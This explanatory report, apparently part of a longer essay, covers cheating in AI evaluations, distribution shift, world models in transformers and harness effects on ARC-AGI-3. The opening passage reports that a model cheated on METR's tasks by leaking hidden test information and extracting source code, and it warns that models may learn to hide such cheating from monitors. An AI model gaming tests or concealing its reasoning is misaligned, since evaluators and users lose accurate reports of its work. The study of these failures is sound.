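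Similar behavior has made a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to estimate its time horizon in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

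| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so counting cheating as failure puts the horizon below the length of these tasks, while either of the other rules puts it above.

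METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest, 11.3 hours, would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. This figure is the most relevant one for a customer who wants the work done, because it counts cheating as failure. It may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly.

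Outcome training is a likely cause of the cheating, because it rewards successful tricks that the scorer misses, while training on prediction doesn't reward a trick for working. METR doesn't say that outcome training caused the cheating, and adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often it occurs. A model trained only to predict text might also cheat, since people write about exploiting tests.

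Training that penalizes a model for cheating described in its written reasoning may teach it concealment, because the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. It also warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

Written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short, and whether another model can tell from the reasoning which answer it supports. The paper concludes that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning, or that the reasoning shows which answer it supports.

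Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers helps when the steps can be checked. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this reduced cheating and improved accuracy on their arithmetic problems. They generated each problem from a diagram of its steps, so a program could check the model's reasoning against the diagram. Zhu and colleagues found that exact scores for each move made agents more reliable in the frozen lake game when turns were short. On a tool-use benchmark, where such scores could not be calculated, methods that estimated the value of each step did no better than rewarding the result alone.

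## How the gap would show when conditions change

On jobs like those in its notes, the heat pump firm's model may do exactly what someone who understands the machines would do, such as testing the capacitor when the compressor hums. To find out whether the model has learned more than the technician's habits, the firm has to change the conditions. For example, a new make of heat pump might hum whenever it is working normally. Someone who understands compressors would soon stop testing capacitors on it, but a model that had learned only what usually follows "hums" would keep testing them. This kind of difference between the situations in the training data and those the model encounters in use is called a *distribution shift*.

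### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example at the firm | How to test this change by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are unfamiliar | A make of heat pump that appears in none of the notes | Measure the model's log loss on the technician's own notes about that make |
| The model's outputs become its inputs | The arm has removed a part that the technician would have left in | On a familiar make, have the model continue a technician's note in one run and its own in another |
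| Observing becomes acting | The arm replaces a compressor although nobody has smelled a burnt winding | Present the same entry once as the technician's action and once as the model's own |
| The instructions disappear | The arm arrives at a house without a complaint or a job sheet | Give the model the same job with and without the complaint |

A model's errors can compound when its own outputs lead to notes unlike any the technician wrote. Acting can also cause self-delusion, even when the notes look normal. Without instructions, a model can still predict, but its best prediction is spread over everything the technician ever did in a cellar, from repairs to annual cleaning.

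In practice these changes tend to happen together. An unfamiliar make leads the arm into a mistake, the mistake goes into its notes, and the arm then acts on those notes. A test that changes everything at once can show that the arm fails, but not why.

People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, so the firm needs to compare the arm's decline with the technician's. If the technician's success rate falls from 90% to 80% on the new make and the arm's falls from 85% to 30%, the new make is somewhat harder for both, but most of the arm's decline has another cause.

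### Telling a predictor from a competent performer

The table describes a pure predictor. A model with outcome training may behave like either.

| | Expected of a predictor | Expected of a competent performer | Rival explanation for a failure | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Makes the measurements that people usually recorded | Measures when the result could change what it does next | It couldn't have used the result | Give it the result for free and see whether its repairs improve |
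| Goal initiation | Starts projects about as often as people did, with or without their reasons | Starts a project where it finds a problem worth solving | Its instructions or later training discourage projects of its own | Plant a problem in half the offices, and allow new projects in half of each group |
| Decomposition | Divides a task the way finished reports usually do | Chooses parts that could settle the question, and changes them if they don't | It planned well but did the parts badly | Have it carry out a professional's plan, and a professional carry out its plan |
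| Long-task management | Continues its log plausibly, mistakes included | Checks the log against the facts and repairs the damage | The harness had dropped the facts it needed | Plant an error in the log and keep the facts that contradict it in view |

Suppose a robot arm repairs 80% of familiar machines but only 40% of an unfamiliar make. If someone gives it the winding's resistance and its success rate on the unfamiliar make rises to 75%, the arm could use the measurement but wasn't taking it. If the rate rises only to 45%, exploration wasn't the main problem, and the arm may lack information about what resistance is normal for that make.

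The test of goal initiation needs to vary both whether the office assistant has permission to start projects and whether the office has a planted problem. If permission leads the assistant to start projects mainly in offices with a planted problem, its instructions or training had been holding it back. If permission leads it to start equally many projects in every office, it is imitating people's habit of starting projects.

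Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a predictor whose records contain many people checking their logs will check its own log too, at least in situations like theirs. The firm can search its ten years of notes to see whether a test situation is new, but nobody can be sure of that for a model trained on much of the internet.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training transformers from scratch on a world they knew completely, the streets of Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and the directions a taxi travelled between them. One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, and another from random walks.

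The shortest-path model gave valid directions for 99% of new pairs, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. A route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, shortest-path model | Valid routes, random-walk model |
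|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include one, and about a third became invalid. So a single detour was often enough to make a route invalid. The experimenters overrode about one turn in a hundred and left the streets open, although Vafa describes the test as closing 1% of the streets in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024).

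Checking whether each predicted turn is legal would not have revealed the problem, because it is a weak test of whether a model knows the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, since the columns are rarely full.

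They therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. On a scale where a correct map scores 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

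Training on random walks thus prepared a model for detours better than training on the shortest routes. Random walks reach places where a driver on the shortest route would never be, so they show which turns are possible from there. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random-walk model was much larger and had about 30 times as many routes to learn from. However, Vafa and colleagues trained a third model of that larger size on near-shortest routes, ten times as many as the shortest-path model had, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model did. Variety therefore probably mattered more than size. Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as the experimenters forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly.

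### A good map and a lost driver

The strange map drawn from the random-walk model's routes may differ from the map inside the model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate representation of Manhattan. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy when the taxi was there. They also altered the activity to represent the taxi as being at an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this made the model choose the turn to the destination in at least one ride, which indicates that it uses this representation to navigate. They found a kind of compass that pointed towards the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant places.

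The model made errors when it misrepresented the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their representations overlap. When a long journey is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a different one can become stronger. The model then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's current one.

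Such journeys were very rare in training. Only 0.1% of training positions were at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from its destination, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. Forced detours create the same situation by repeatedly sending the taxi away from its goal. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the model made illegal turns much less often.

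A model can make the same wrong turn because its map is faulty or because it has lost track of its position, but the two problems need different remedies. Training on more varied routes might teach a model streets it doesn't know, while a model that knows the streets but loses its place may need practice on long journeys. The random-walk model, which withstood detours fairly well, may have lost its place. The shortest-path model failed much sooner and may lack an accurate map.

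### Orbits without gravity

A model can also handle new situations but fail when the question changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the planets and their sun from their positions so far. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

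The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After training on a small number of true forces, the model predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its predictions. It found a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas didn't even include the distance. When they gave a comparison model the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

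Predicting a planet's next position doesn't require Newton's law. Each simulated planet is affected only by its sun and moves along a fixed ellipse, so a model that has seen enough of the ellipse can continue it. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The test also required the planet's mass, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass. But mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, just as a heavy stone and a light one fall equally fast, so it can barely be inferred from the record. This may explain some of the errors, but not the formulas that omit distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, still describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

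Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict Othello moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Their models tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that in the taxi model, intersections with the same legal turns also had similar representations. This made many of the model's errors about position harmless, because a turn that was legal at the mistaken intersection was also legal at the real one.

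A model can achieve low log loss without distinguishing between faults as early as a task may require. If two faults in a heat pump both lead the technician to test the capacitor next, the model can predict that entry without distinguishing them. By the time the technician's notes for the two faults differ, they include a new reading that shows which fault it is. But if a firm asks the model to order parts before anyone has taken that reading, the model has to distinguish the faults without it.

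### What competence implies

These failures all concern models trained to predict. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, starts from competence at reaching goals. It proves that an agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action leads from one state to another.

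The proof recovers that estimate from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, we ask an arm to choose between two goals for the next 20 times it tries to reset a stalled heat pump, restarting it more than k times or at most k times. A competent arm chooses the more likely goal. If it switches from the first goal to the second when k reaches about 14, its behaviour implies that a reset works about 70% of the time.

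Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals, and let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered estimate is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an action that works half the time and an agent within 10% of the best possible, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for goals that have to be reached on the next step, because an agent can be perfect at those even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

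The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the current state and to agents that choose partly at random, although the model recovered from a partly random agent is less accurate.

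It follows that an agent without an accurate model of its environment must fail at some goals with many steps. The theorem doesn't apply to an arbitrary predictor, because low log loss isn't the same as competence at reaching goals. It also doesn't show that an agent with an accurate model will be competent. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent could still plan badly. The random-walk taxi model, for example, had a good map and still took illegal turns.

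### Knowing the position and choosing the wrong move

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* tries to measure how much a model's actions fall short of what it knows. Its experiments used the same model that Arghal and colleagues had tested, GPT-OSS-20B, and a similar nine-by-nine maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole maze and whether it held the key, reasoned in writing, and chose one of four directions. The maze was the same in all 200 runs, which contained 3,194 decisions.

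The researchers trained small classifiers to read the model's apparent beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity. They also estimated how much it valued each state, based on the moves it chose. They then defined

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

where both expected values use the model's estimated beliefs and values. For example, suppose the model appears to believe that the key is on the right with a probability of 0.8 and on the left with a probability of 0.2. If a step towards the key is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2. A model that moves left has a gap of 0.6. Even the best move falls 0.2 short of what the model could expect if it knew where the key was, and this part of the loss comes from uncertainty.

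| Average over all decisions | Moving before reasoning | Moving after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning made the model's moves fit its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs became less precise. In states left out of the classifier's training, the classifier placed the model within one square of its true position 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% after.

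This measurement's weak point is its estimate of what the model values. In states the estimate was not trained on, it predicted the model's move only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap before reasoning therefore depends on values that barely predict behaviour, and part of its decline may reflect a better estimate of the values rather than a better choice of moves. The loss of precision is also ambiguous, because the classifiers read the last few tokens before the move, when the model's internal activity may mainly represent the chosen move even if the model still has access to its position.

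Other results don't depend on the estimated values. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning, asked it six questions about its situation, and recorded which move it favoured. In 161 cases, its preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these it answered all six questions correctly both before and after the change. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it. These failures resemble the knowing-doing gap in slot-machine games, where a model can calculate which arm to pull and then pull another.

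Because the model had further training, the experiment can't show that prediction caused the gap. The experiment also didn't change the conditions, but the same measurements could help explain why an agent fails after they change. If an agent in an unfamiliar maze still represents its position correctly but walks into walls, better perception won't help much.

### How far past behaviour can predict new behaviour

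Watching an agent in familiar conditions may not reveal what it will do in new ones, even if the agent is competent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer can infer. They assume that the agent has correct beliefs about what each of its decisions causes in the familiar setting and always chooses the one it expects to have the best results.

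Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure affects how well the treatments work, and 40% of the patients in the familiar setting have a certain blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at this level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that fit all the familiar data equally well. Working through them gives these success rates:

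| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients with that blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can give different predictions because patients who naturally have that blood pressure may differ in hidden ways from patients who have it only because of the drug. An AI that uses the first model will choose B, and one that uses the second will choose A. Nobody can tell from an AI's past decisions which model it uses.

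Sometimes past behaviour does rule out a decision. For the patients who already had that blood pressure, the results are known. For everyone else, the worst case for B is that it would always fail and A would always succeed. The advantage of B over A is therefore at least

P(that blood pressure and success, with B) + P(that blood pressure and failure, with A) − 1

In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI could still choose A. If 90% of the familiar patients had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the result would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the AI would certainly choose B. Behaviour is easier to predict when the new condition was already common.

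Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI knows only that something will change, and not how, an observer can't rule out any decision the AI might make. Ten years of sensible repairs at home therefore don't guarantee the heat pump firm anything about how an arm will act abroad if it is told only that "the machines are different there". The firm could narrow the possibilities by observing the arm in several settings.

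These bounds all assume that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions. Bellot and colleagues consider this reasonable for an AI trained by reinforcement learning in the familiar setting. It is less reasonable for a predictor, which may mistake the results of an informed person's actions for the results its own actions would have.

### Games without instructions

Removing the instructions is a particularly severe change, because the agent has to find out what to do as well as how to do it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this with unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed it on their first attempt.

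The benchmark is meant to test exploration, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning. The goal-setting it tests is mostly goal inference, because the game's designer has decided what counts as winning and the prompt includes "Your goal is to win." The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would initiate a goal of its own.

A completed level earns

score = min(1.15, human's actions / model's actions)²

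where the human is a fairly efficient player. A model that needs 100 actions where this player needed 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and completing only the first of five levels in every game would earn at most 6.7%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, so even the best model rarely got beyond the introductory levels, if it completed those.

| Date | Model | What the harness did | Score |
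|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Carried the model's last reply over to its next turn | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness: kept the notes the model chose to keep | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter: preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations | 99.9% |

The 0.50% score shows that a leading model couldn't handle the games in that set-up, but it doesn't show that the model lacked every ability they required. In an early experiment reported in *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on a different one. The model could evidently read the grid and choose useful actions, and on some games it lacked only a strategy that people could supply. When a harness supplies such strategies, the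 score reflects the designers' ability more than what the model can work out by itself.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a more general harness, which preserved a model's earlier reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew long. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings, so its earlier failure wasn't simply an inability to understand the game.

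The two September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both runs used the same model, so the difference of 37 percentage points shows the effect of the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The appropriate comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

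Although the harness made such a difference, the 99.9% is also evidence about the model, because the adapter only let the model reuse its own earlier work and didn't tell it the rules or goal of any game. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. The 62.7% measures something slightly different, because the model had to decide what was worth writing down, which is part of managing a long project.

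The scores don't show how much these abilities came from training in prediction. The foundation suspects that models did well on its two earlier benchmarks partly because they had trained on many similar puzzles. It found that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. If developers have since trained models on many invented games, a game without instructions may no longer be unfamiliar to them. The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping the test games private and making them unlike the public ones.

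It also reports that "base LLMs" still did poorly on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses the term for general-purpose language models that answer without extended reasoning. These models may have had a great deal of training beyond text prediction, so the result does not necessarily show how well prediction alone would do.
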